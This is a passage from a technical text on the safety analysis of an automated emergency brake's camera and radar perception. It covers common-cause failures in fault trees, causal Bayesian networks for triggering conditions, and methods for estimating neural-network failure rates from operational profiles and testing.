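This is eleven times the first result, and more than 99% of the joint misses happen in fog. A test report that gives only the two averages would be the same in both cases.

The example assumes a pessimistic miss rate for the radar in fog, which radar usually handles much better than a camera does. If the radar's miss rate stayed at 2% in all weather, the joint rate would return to 0.04%, even with the camera missing 30% of pedestrians in fog. Multiplying the two miss rates at the AND gate gives the wrong answer only when a common cause affects both sensors. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor, but the team still has to look for circumstances that affect both, such as wet snow on the front of the car or a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van.

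The team can check the assumption by testing both sensors on the same encounters. If the sensors missed pedestrians independently, both would miss in about 40 of 100,000 encounters. If the logs contain about 450 joint misses, the AND gate's independence assumption is wrong, even if nobody has yet identified fog as the cause.

### Common-cause events

A standard repair is to add an event that makes several parts fail together. Open-PSA's *Meta-Logical Layer*, part of an open format for exchanging such models, describes the simplest version, the beta-factor model. It assumes all parts in a group have the same failure probability Q. β is the probability that all of them fail, given that one has failed. The analyst splits each basic event into an independent failure and a shared failure. The model ignores the chance that several parts fail independently at the same time, so the joint probability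 is β × Q.

In the fog example, β would have to be about 23%, since 0.23 × 2% is roughly 0.45%. That value is right for one town, but β depends on how common fog is as well as on the sensors. In a town where fog is present in only 1% of encounters, each sensor misses 0.82% of pedestrians and β falls to 11%. A team that used 23% in the second town would overestimate the joint rate by a factor of two. Using 11% in the first town would be more dangerous, because it would underestimate the joint rate by about half. The requirement that both sensors have the same miss probability is also awkward for a camera and a radar, which rarely do.

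The team can avoid β by making fog a separate basic event. The main cut set then has three members: fog, a camera miss in fog and a radar miss in fog. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.45%. When the car goes on sale elsewhere, the team only has to change the 5% probability of fog.

### Separate trees for separate conditions

Another repair is to draw one tree for fog and one for all other weather. Many fault tree tools support this with house events, which Open-PSA's *Fault Tree Layer* treats as switches that are either true or false. Ansys' tool documentation, *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, describes them as background conditions whose probability is often 1 or 0. The analyst switches fog on and gets a joint miss rate of 9%, then switches it off and gets 0.003%. Weighting these rates by 5% for fog and 95% for other weather gives 0.45% again. In Open-PSA's format the switch is false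 by default, so an analyst who forgets to set it will calculate the risk without fog.

In MoSAFE, Czarnecki and Kuwajima favour a similar division into conditions, but they disagree with ISO 21448's requirement that developers identify triggering conditions. They argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary, because a network can miss an object owing to image noise or a background that nobody can describe. They consider it enough to divide the operational design domain into groups and measure the error rate in each.

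The fog example partly supports them. A team that logs both sensors together would measure a joint rate of 0.45% without knowing about fog. But the figure would be valid only for roads with the same share of fog, and the team would not know what to change. If it measured the sensors separately and multiplied the rates, it would repeat the original mistake because of the unnoticed fog inside the group.

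### Histograms instead of single rates

Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes using fault trees to calculate hazard probabilities over a vehicle's whole life. The company considers a single failure probability acceptable for hardware but not for software or machine learning. It replaces each single probability with a histogram built from simulated and real drives, for instance of the time between violations of a safety limit. A computer repeatedly draws values from the basic events' histograms and combines them through the tree's gates to produce a histogram for every higher event, including the hazard.

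The intermediate events happen far more often than crashes, so a team can compare how often they occur in simulation and on real roads, and investigate the largest differences. The proposed measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. After the vehicle goes into service, the team can use the same comparison to detect that the vehicle is meeting conditions they did not expect.

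Histograms do not remove the independence problem by themselves. Suppose each sensor has a histogram of miss rates, with 0.53% in most encounters and 30% in the foggy ones. If the computer draws from the two histograms separately, it combines the two foggy rates in only 0.25% of draws, and the average rate at which both sensors miss is again 0.04%. To get 0.45%, it has to draw both values from the same encounter.

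The presentation explains a process and gives no results from a vehicle. It acknowledges that the process depends entirely on the quality of the trees, that the trees may omit unknown triggering conditions, and that nobody knows which divergence value counts as safe.

### When the tree becomes unmanageable

Accounting for fog takes two fault trees, one with fog present and one with it absent. Ten such conditions take 1,024 trees, and the team needs a miss rate for each of the two sensors in every tree. A computer can easily evaluate that many trees, but the team will not have enough data to estimate all the rates. If fog is present in 5% of encounters, darkness in 30% and a dirty lens in 2%, and the three are unrelated, all of them coincide in 30 of 100,000 encounters. Even if each sensor misses 30% of pedestrians under those conditions, the team can expect only about three joint misses from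 which to estimate the rate.

The conditions are usually related. Rain makes roads slippery and lenses dirty, so the team also has to know how often the conditions occur together. Fog varies in density, which a condition modeled as either present or absent can't represent. Each additional top event brings its own causes and scenarios, which Zeller lists among the open problems of the CFDT.

Conventional systems have some of these difficulties too. *Extension of common measures of importance for dynamic and dependent tree theory* calls the assumptions of independence and constant failure rates inappropriate for modern engineering systems. It builds on Andrews and Tolo's 2023 method for handling dependent events and changing failure rates within a fault tree.

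An ordinary fault tree is still a good choice for the emergency brake while the team can name two or three shared conditions and measure both sensors in each. When the same conditions appear under most of the basic events and also influence one another, the tree becomes a poor choice and a Bayesian network is easier to maintain, because fog appears in the network once, as a variable that both sensors depend on.

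## Modelling dependent causes with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it. In a Bayesian network for the emergency brake, for example, fog would be a parent of both the camera network's result and the radar's. Safety analysts in many fields already use Bayesian networks. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists a probabilistic version of FMEA among its examples.

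An analyst can also build the network from an existing fault tree, as Dai (2025) did for object detection failures in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Each event becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a probability table. For an AND gate, the table gives a failure probability of 1 if all the parents have failed and 0 otherwise.

The analyst can then add details that the tree could not represent. Occlusion can have three states (none, partial and heavy) instead of two. One variable can influence several others, so shared causes appear in the graph. The entries in a gate's table can lie between 0 and 1, which suits a cause that only sometimes has its effect, such as rain that hides one pedestrian in ten.

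### From variables to answers

The team first chooses the variables. These include the outcome it wants to predict (such as a missed pedestrian), the triggering conditions that affect the outcome, and anything that affects several of those conditions. The team gives each variable a short list of possible states.

Next, the team draws the arrows. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, prefer to have experts draw the graph and to learn the probability tables from data. A graph is hard to learn from data because the number of candidate graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and several graphs can fit the same data equally well. Experts can justify an arrow, such as one from weather to light, but they are prone to bias when they estimate probabilities.

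To fill a table, the team counts. The miss rate for high luminance in snow, for example, is the number of objects missed under those conditions divided by the number of objects that appeared under them. The graph then determines the probability of any combination of states:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The last step is to query the network. Gansch and colleagues give a small example with three variables: the weather, the luminance of an object (how much light comes from it), and whether a camera-based detector misses the object. Weather affects both luminance and the detector, and luminance affects the detector. These are their tables:

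| Weather | Share of objects | Luminance low / medium / high | Miss rate at low / medium / high luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 60% | 5% / 40% / 55% | 4.0% / 3.5% / 4.0% |
| rain | 30% | 20% / 60% / 20% | 7.5% / 7.0% / 8.0% |
| snow | 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | 11.0% / 9.0% / 10.5% |

Summing over all nine combinations gives an overall miss rate of 5.5%. The analyst can also query the network backwards to infer the weather when the detector missed an object. It was sunny in 41% of misses, rainy in 40% and snowy in 19%. Sun accounts for the largest share because sunshine is so common, even though the detector misses only 3.8% of objects in it.

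Backward queries are useful for diagnosis but easy to misread. Dai reports posterior probabilities of 58.72% for occlusion and 45.76% for adverse weather, and concludes that these contribute most to detection failures. A posterior probability supports that conclusion only if it is well above the condition's ordinary frequency. Dai's thesis rightly plots the posterior probabilities alongside the ordinary frequencies.

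### Observing high luminance and imposing it

Among objects with high luminance, the detector misses 4.8%, which is less than the average of 5.5%. Brighter pictures therefore seem to help. But 82.5% of the objects with high luminance appear in sunshine, 15% in rain and 2.5% in snow, so the comparison mostly shows that the detector works better in good weather:

0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% ≈ 4.8%

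Suppose the team could instead give every object high luminance without changing the weather. The shares of sun, rain and snow would stay at 60%, 30% and 10%:

0.60 × 4.0% + 0.30 × 8.0% + 0.10 × 10.5% ≈ 5.9%

The detector now does worse than average. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(luminance = high). In the graph, it deletes every arrow that points to luminance, because the weather no longer decides how bright the object is. The tables give these miss rates for all three levels:

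| Luminance | Observed | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| high | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The team can calculate the right-hand column without performing the intervention, because it has recorded the weather. In his thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) gives the general formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

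Here z is a set of variables that blocks every path from x to y that begins with an arrow into x, and that includes no effects of x. In the example, z is the weather. Adee points out that randomised experiments are often impossible or unethical in automated driving, so analysts usually have to calculate effects from observational data.

The calculation is reliable only if the arrows are correct. Gansch and colleagues show this with a graph that has only luminance and the detector's result. An arrow in either direction fits the observations equally well, but if it ran from the result to luminance, setting the luminance would have no effect on misses in the model. The correct direction is obvious here because a missed detection doesn't darken the object. It is much less obvious for traffic density and driving speed, which can each influence the other, because a Bayesian network cannot contain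 a loop.

### Two designs for a brightness correction

Gansch and colleagues use the example to compare two versions of a safety measure that changes each picture's brightness before it reaches the detector. An engineer who relied on the observed miss rates would make pictures brighter, while one who relied on the imposed rates would aim for medium brightness.

The design based on the causal effect changes 40% of the high-luminance pictures and 10% of the low-luminance ones to medium luminance. This lowers the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.39%, or about 11 fewer misses per 10,000 objects. The design based on the correlation leaves high-luminance pictures alone and brightens some of the others. This raises the miss rate to 5.66%, or about 16 more misses per 10,000 objects than with no change. Changing half of the medium-luminance pictures to high and 10% of the low-luminance ones to medium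 reproduces the 5.66% figure.

These effects are small, and even a correction that gave every picture medium luminance would only reach 5.1%. The calculation also assumes that a corrected picture affects the detector in the same way as a scene that originally had that luminance. This is doubtful for dark pictures, since brightening them also amplifies the noise and can't restore details the camera never recorded.

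The team can easily check the assumption for a brightness correction by running corrected copies of stored pictures through the detector. The causal calculation is more useful for conditions that nobody can change in a recording, such as how many cars surrounded the pedestrian.

### What happens without the weather

Suppose the team forgot the weather and drew only an arrow from luminance to the detector's result. Luminance would then have no parents, so the model would predict the same result whether luminance was observed or imposed. The model would use the observed miss rates to evaluate both brightness corrections.

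| Design | Miss rate predicted without weather | Miss rate with weather in the model |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| based on the correlation | 5.35% | 5.66% |
| based on the causal effect | 5.54% | 5.39% |

An analyst using the model without weather would choose the harmful correction and reject the useful one. More data would not help, because the model already reproduces the observed relation between luminance and misses perfectly. Leaving out weather violates the most demanding assumption of a causal Bayesian network, which is that no common cause is missing from the graph. A fault tree with independent basic events also assumes that there are no unlisted common causes, but violating that assumption usually makes a probability wrong, whereas in a causal Bayesian network it can make the sign of an effect wrong.

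Moving the car to a different region may reveal a cause missing from the model. Suppose the new region has 30% sun, 40% rain and 30% snow. With only the weather shares changed, the full model predicts a miss rate of 7.2%. The model without weather predicts 5.9%, even with the correct luminance distribution for the new region. If tests there found 7.2%, the team would know that something other than luminance had changed.

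The model also needs enough data in every cell of its tables. High luminance in snow accounts for 1% of objects, so 10,000 objects provide about 100 examples. If the detector missed ten of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18% at 95% confidence. This uncertainty has a larger effect when the analyst imposes high luminance instead of observing it, because the snow cell, which has the least data, then has a weight of 10% instead of 2.5% in the calculated miss rate.

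### Two measures of importance

Gansch and colleagues apply two of the importance measures for fault trees to Bayesian networks. Birnbaum importance measures how strongly the probability of the top event T responds to the probability of a basic event N. In a tree with independent events, it is

P(T | N occurs) − P(T | N does not occur).

Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the probability of the top event would fall if the basic event never happened:

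P(T) / P(T | N does not occur).

The two measures can rank failures very differently, because Birnbaum importance reflects how much damage a failure would do, while risk reduction worth reflects how much preventing it would help. In the fault tree for the emergency brake, where the car needs a detection from only one sensor, unresponsive brakes have a Birnbaum importance of almost 1, because the car can't stop without them. Their risk reduction worth is only 1.02, since they almost always respond. A miss by the camera network has a Birnbaum importance of 0.02, because it matters only if the radar misses the pedestrian too. Its risk reduction worth is about 19, because nearly every failure in the tree involves such a miss.

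### A two-sensor system as a tree and as a network

For their main comparison, Gansch and colleagues model two redundant sensors and a fusion step. They describe their numbers as close to a potential application, but the numbers do not come from a real perception system. Small objects and occlusion impair Sensor 1, while dense traffic and distance impair Sensor 2.

The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, object size and traffic density both influence occlusion, since other vehicles hide small objects more easily. Dense traffic affects Sensor 2 directly and Sensor 1 through occlusion. The network's gates are also imperfect. The fusion step misses an object with a probability of 95% if both sensors miss it, and 0.01% if only one does.

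| Triggering condition | Birnbaum importance, tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum importance, network (× 10⁻⁴) | Risk reduction worth, tree | Risk reduction worth, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| heavy occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |

Occlusion ranks third by Birnbaum importance in the tree but first in the network, while dense traffic moves from last to third. Dense traffic and distance tie by risk reduction worth in the tree, but dense traffic ranks clearly first in the network.

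The infinite values arise because, in the tree, Sensor 2 can miss an object only if traffic is dense and the object is far away. Without dense traffic, the tree contains no misses. In the network, Sensor 2 still misses 0.32% of close objects in light traffic. This difference has little to do with dependence between causes, and an analyst could correct it in the tree by adding a basic event for misses without a known trigger.

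Occlusion's first place is also misleading, because heavy occlusion often coincides with dense traffic, which impairs the other sensor as well. The miss rate is about 4.4 per 10,000 higher when heavy occlusion is observed than when it is absent. If the analyst imposes heavy occlusion and leaves the traffic unchanged, the increase is only about 2.2 per 10,000, the smallest of the four. The other three conditions have no parents in the network, so their values stay the same. A team that applied the standard fault-tree formula to the network would therefore start with occlusion, the condition whose removal helps least.

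Gansch and colleagues recognise the problem and propose interventional versions of the measures. With the standard formula, eliminating all occlusion appears to reduce misses by a factor of 2.49. The interventional risk reduction worth is

P(T) / P(T | do(X = reference state)),

which gives a factor of 1.97.

The dependence matters less for the overall miss rate. According to the network's tables, Sensor 1 misses 1.5% of objects and Sensor 2 misses 1.2%. Treating these misses as independent gives a miss rate after fusion of 0.0176%, while the full network gives 0.0186%. The shared cause raises this rate by only 6%, whereas fog in the earlier example raised the joint miss rate by a factor of eleven. A team could reasonably keep its fault tree here if it only wanted the overall probability.

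### Pairs of conditions and separate paths

An analyst can also impose two conditions at once. With heavy occlusion and dense traffic, the system misses about 32 times as many objects as with no occlusion and light traffic, the largest effect of any pair. Heavy occlusion multiplies the miss rate by 3.95 in light traffic, and dense traffic multiplies it by 8.13 when nothing is occluded. The product of these factors is 32.1. The effects multiply because each condition weakens a different sensor and the fusion step behaves almost like an AND gate.

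Combined conditions raise the miss rate less when they affect the same sensor. Heavy occlusion of a small object multiplies the rate by only 9.72 because Sensor 2 can still detect the object. The analysis resembles a search for cut sets, but it also covers combinations that make a miss more likely without guaranteeing it.

Dense traffic affects the fusion step along two paths, one through occlusion and one through Sensor 2. Gansch and colleagues calculate the effect of each path by setting traffic to dense for that path and to light for the other. Dense traffic multiplies the miss rate by 1.19 when it acts only through occlusion and by 8.13 when it acts only through Sensor 2. Occlusion alone accounts for 2% of the total increase, Sensor 2 alone accounts for 82%, and the remaining 16% occurs only when both paths are active. The team should therefore improve Sensor 2 in dense traffic before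 it works on occlusion.

Gansch and colleagues also conclude that the fusion step is the most critical component, and that a better fusion algorithm would reduce misses substantially. Their tables give only limited support for this. Almost 99% of the system's misses occur when both sensors miss the object. A fusion step that receives only the sensors' detection results can't recover an object that neither sensor detected. To do so, it would need more information, such as earlier images or weak signals that the sensors discarded.

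In the pairwise results for light traffic, moving an object from close to far away lowers the miss rate by about a quarter, the opposite of what most sensor engineers would expect. The same pattern also appears in the input table for Sensor 2, where the miss rate in light traffic is 0.24% for distant objects and 0.32% for close ones. In data from a real system, this would be a reason to check how many examples the two entries are based on.

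### Lidar networks built from road data

Earlier work did base its probability tables on real driving data. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) studied a neural network that detects objects with four lidars on the roof of a car. Most of the data came from highways around Stuttgart. Two experts drew a graph with seven variables. In it, weather affects the road surface and the illumination, both of these affect reflections, and reflections contribute to missed detections. Occlusion and truncation (when part of an object lies outside the view) contribute to them directly.

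The team divided the area around the car into cells of 20 m by 10 m and learned separate tables for each cell, because fog, for example, affects distant objects more than close ones. The resulting maps show that the lidar system tended to miss fewer objects near the car and more when they were largely occluded. In the maps for fully visible objects, some cells had a miss rate of zero beside cells with much higher rates. The experts wanted more data for these cells, since an isolated zero probably means the cell had too few examples.

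When the team used the network to predict misses from one condition at a time, its accuracy was between 72% and 76%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the overall share of misses. If the lidar detected 75% of all objects, a model that always predicted a detection would be right 75% of the time.

The team also calculated, for each cell, the probability of daylight or heavy occlusion given a miss, and called this causal inference. But it is the same backward query as in the luminance example, where sunshine ranked first because it was common. Gansch and colleagues, who include one member of the lidar team, later classified this work as correlational inference on a causal graph.

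### Searching for a missing common cause

A follow-up, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), looks for causes that the experts left out. For each object in the test data, a program looks up the probability that the learned tables assign to the actual outcome. It flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects had outcomes as rare as the rarest 5% in the training data. It flagged about 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine.

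The experts found a possible new cause in 33 of the 62 flagged scenes in the run they examined for misses. They noted traffic density 20 times, vehicle dimensions 20 times and cars on a trailer five times. They also noted eight labelling errors, where the fault may have been in the annotations rather than the detector.

The team then added traffic density to the graph and reran the test. The number of flagged scenes fell by about 25% for misses and about 50% for occlusion, so the experts accepted traffic density as a common cause of both. They rejected vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) because adding it increased the number of flagged scenes. They could not decide whether city driving mattered, because the data contained only 863 points from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways.

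The search is a practical way to find omissions, but a drop in flagged scenes shows only that a variable improves predictions. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, unrecorded variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They also split their data at random, so the test scenes may closely resemble the training scenes. The search would miss a cause that never varied during the recordings. The team can also test a suspected cause only after someone has labelled it, and the data had no labels for cars on trailers.

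### Evidential networks for poorly known probabilities

A Bayesian network's probability tables don't show whether an entry of 10% comes from 10,000 examples or from an expert's guess. Adee's thesis notes that the network requires reasonably accurate probabilities and a complete account of the dependences, and cites an argument that analysts seldom have either.

Evidential networks relax the first requirement. They build on Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. An expert who doesn't know whether a lidar will detect a car can assign some probability to "detected or not detected". The belief in an outcome is the total probability that definitely supports it. Its plausibility also includes the probability that might support it. The gap between belief and plausibility reflects the analyst's ignorance.

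Adee adds an "unknown" state for things that the model does not cover. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) gives the example of a perception system that recognises only cars and pedestrians. The team can collect more observations if it is unsure how often the system confuses the two, but it has to extend the model if the system meets something that is neither.

In Adee's worked example, experts distribute the probability for a car detector as follows:

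| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| detected | 40.0% |
| not detected | 11.6% |
| unknown | 11.6% |
| detected or not detected | 16.8% |
| any of the three | 20.0% |

The belief in a detection is 40%. Its plausibility in the ordinary theory is 76.8%, the sum of the first, fourth and fifth rows. Adee instead calculates separate plausibilities for different kinds of ignorance. The part due to "detected or not detected" is 20 percentage points when the lidar performs poorly and 10 points when it performs well. He suggests the team gather better evidence about poor performance.

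The advice is sensible, but the experts had supplied the tables and already believed they knew less about poor performance. The calculation carries their uncertainty through the graph but does not test it. Adee concedes the method is hard to combine with learning from data, because recordings rarely have a label for "unknown", and he uses ordinary causal networks for the lidar data. When a team has counts, a confidence interval for each table entry is simpler and has a clearer meaning. Evidential networks are more useful early in a design, before data are available.

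### A test that would check the arrows

Gansch and colleagues list validation with data from a real complex system as the first task for future work, possibly with simulated data as an intermediate step. The lidar studies used real data, but they tested how well the networks predicted misses in the conditions the car happened to encounter. A model can pass that test even if it omits a common cause, as the luminance model does when it leaves out weather.

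For a stronger test, the team could use the network to predict the effect of a change, make the change, and measure the result. For the emergency brake, it could stage encounters on a test track with parked cars hiding part of a dummy pedestrian, choosing the degree of occlusion at random for each run. If the measured miss rates were closer to the interventional predictions than to the rates observed in ordinary traffic, the team would have evidence for the arrows around occlusion. It would still have to rely on its experts for arrows from causes it can't set, such as the weather.

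## Estimating how often a neural component fails in use

Fault trees and Bayesian networks take failure rates as inputs. Unlike a relay, the camera network has no fixed failure rate, so the team has to estimate one for the roads where its customers will drive. Software engineers already have methods for this, because ordinary programs also fail only on certain inputs.

### Failure rates weighted by use

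A demand is one occasion on which a system has to act. For the emergency brake, it can be one encounter with a pedestrian in the car's path. The probability of failure per demand is the chance that the system fails on the next one. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

P(failure) = Σ O(x) × P(x)

P(x) is the operational profile, the probability that x is the next demand. O(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Testers call whoever or whatever makes that judgement the oracle. The formula doesn't cover ghost braking, which happens without a demand, so the team would count it per hour of driving.

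In practice, the team divides encounters into a few regions and adds up the regions' failure rates, weighting each by its region's share of encounters, as it did with the conditions from the HAZOP list. The figures here are illustrative.

| Region | Failure rate | Share, first town | Contribution | Share, foggier town | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 86% | 0.09% |
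| dusk | 1% | 8% | 0.08% | 8% | 0.08% |
| fog | 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 6% | 0.60% |
| all | | 100% | 0.37% | 100% | 0.77% |

The same network fails about twice as often in the second town, because fog has replaced daylight in one encounter out of 25. The mix of fog and daylight would not matter if the network's failure rate were the same in both. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) has an example of each case. Changing the assumed mix of two kinds of reading question considerably changed the estimated reliability of OpenAI's 4-o, but left that of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 fairly stable.

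The shares come from a usage log, which may be short. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems made of several language models, the assessors fix only how much weight prior belief about usage gets, and consider every way of dividing that weight among the regions. Suppose the log contains 100 encounters, 2 of them in fog, and prior belief counts as much as 2 further encounters. If both of those were in fog, the estimated failure rate would be 0.56%, and if both were by day, it would be 0.36%. With 10,000 logged encounters in the same proportions, the two estimates agree to within a thousandth of a percentage point or so. The study also recommends regions in which all demands are about equally difficult, because the failure rate of a fog region that contains both light mist and dense fog would change with the weather.

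A test suite designed to find faults gives the wrong estimate of how often a network fails in use. If testers stage equal numbers of encounters by day, at dusk and in fog, the network fails in 3.7% of them, ten times its rate in the first town. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

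Testers can still run extra tests in fog if they correct for them afterwards. Among 10,000 encounters drawn from the first town's profile, only about 200 are in fog. If the network fails in 20 of these, its true failure rate in fog could be from about 6% to 15%. Staging another 2,000 foggy encounters would narrow that range, and the overall estimate would stay correct as long as testers still gave the failure rate in fog a weight of 2%.

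### What a run without failures supports

Teams often want to claim that a failure rate is below some limit because they saw no failures at all. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. A network exactly at the limit passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. The team needs enough tests to make this probability at most 5%:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

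About 30,000 failure-free encounters, drawn from the true profile, therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. For small rates, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same number of encounters.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that the network has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

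The network in the table would fail about 111 times in 30,000 encounters. A network that fails once in 100,000 encounters, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 30,000-encounter tests. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs about 47,400 encounters.

For the most critical systems, with a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the same rule requires three billion hours without a failure. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate those hours, and the manufacturer would almost certainly have replaced the network by then.

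### A reliability model built from small cells

The 30,000 tests treat the network as a black box. Developers can learn more from each picture by altering it slightly many times and counting how often the network's answer becomes wrong. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues combine such local tests with the operational profile. They build on a prototype from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. The result is an estimate of the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

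P(misclassification) = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

This is the same sum as for day, dusk and fog, but over thousands of tiny regions. Dong and colleagues explain the steps with an artificial task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a unit square into two classes.

1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell has the same true label. The closest recorded points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made the cells 0.004 wide and got 250 × 250 of them.
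2. Estimate the profile. The researchers placed a smooth hump over each recorded point and added up the humps. The height of the sum at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's share of future inputs. Repeating this with resampled data shows how uncertain the share is.
3. Measure the error rate in each cell by running the network on random points and comparing its answers with the true label. Recorded points in the cell supply that label. An empty cell gets the label that the network itself chooses most often there. If a cell contains recorded points of both classes, the researchers assume that the network is always wrong in it.
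4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share, add the products, and combine the uncertainties from steps 2 and 3 into an upper bound.

They also applied the model to two more artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
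| dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because the network makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The gap between the test error and the weighted estimate is more worrying. If the test points follow the profile, both estimate the same probability, yet the test error is nearly four times as high in the Siemens example and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues take the low error in the cells as a sign that the network is robust. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. It treats the network's most frequent label in an empty cell as correct, so if the network gives the same wrong label at every random point, the cell's estimated error rate is zero.

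The upper bound also needs checking. For the Siemens example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Its formula uses the square root of the variance, which would put the bound at about 0.88%. The printed bounds for all three datasets fit the formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

### From points to pictures

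A picture from a car's camera has millions of values instead of two, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each picture into a few numbers that capture its main features, and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They test only a random sample of cells, each centred on a picture reconstructed from the dataset. Because errors inside a cell can be too rare to find by simple random sampling, they use a sampling method that approaches them in stages. A proof that the network makes no errors in part of a cell can replace sampling there.

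They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compressing each MNIST picture to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 picture to 16. One CIFAR-10 cell took 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 cells would take about 19 hours. For ordinarily trained networks, the average error over the cells was higher than the test error on both sets. This was the reverse of the result for points in a square.

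The researchers also tested adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures altered to mislead it. On CIFAR-10 this raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the cell-based model's estimate of the probability of misclassification. The two measures rank the networks differently because the test set contains unaltered photographs, whereas each cell contains a reconstructed picture with random pixel changes that a camera may seldom produce.

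Two case studies used a YOLO detector. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training also lowered the estimated probability of misclassification in this case. In the other, a real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs. The same training reduced the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections, from 0.99 to 0.80. For the one-way sign, the score fell to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

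Both case studies cover only classification. The researchers leave object positions, detection timing and tracking to future work. For the underwater vehicle, they also removed pictures with more than one object. A camera network for an emergency brake could not avoid such pictures, since pedestrians often walk in groups.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions:

- Different classes are a minimum distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
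- The dataset follows the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same true label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates of the cells' shares and error rates are independent of one another.
- For pictures, the choice of which cells to test causes most of the uncertainty.

They concede that developers often violate the second assumption on purpose, by collecting equal numbers of each class so that the network learns them all. Their remedy is to reweight the data or add simulated pictures until the dataset resembles real use. The fourth assumption fails wherever the network has a blind spot, which is what a safety analyst most wants to find.

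The model's small cells also limit its use for the emergency brake. Each cell contains one picture and its slight variations, such as added noise. Fog or a carnival costume changes a picture far more, so the model accounts for them only if the dataset contains them. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other model achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Counting failures in 30,000 encounters requires fewer assumptions, because it needs no cells and no assumption about blind spots, but it takes far more driving.

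### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before road tests begin, a team may have good reasons to expect few failures, such as simulation results or a simple backup system that engineers have verified. Bayesian inference can express that expectation as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior.

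In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analysis uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the rate of fatal accidents per mile in automated cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and is certain that it is not below some tiny value, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

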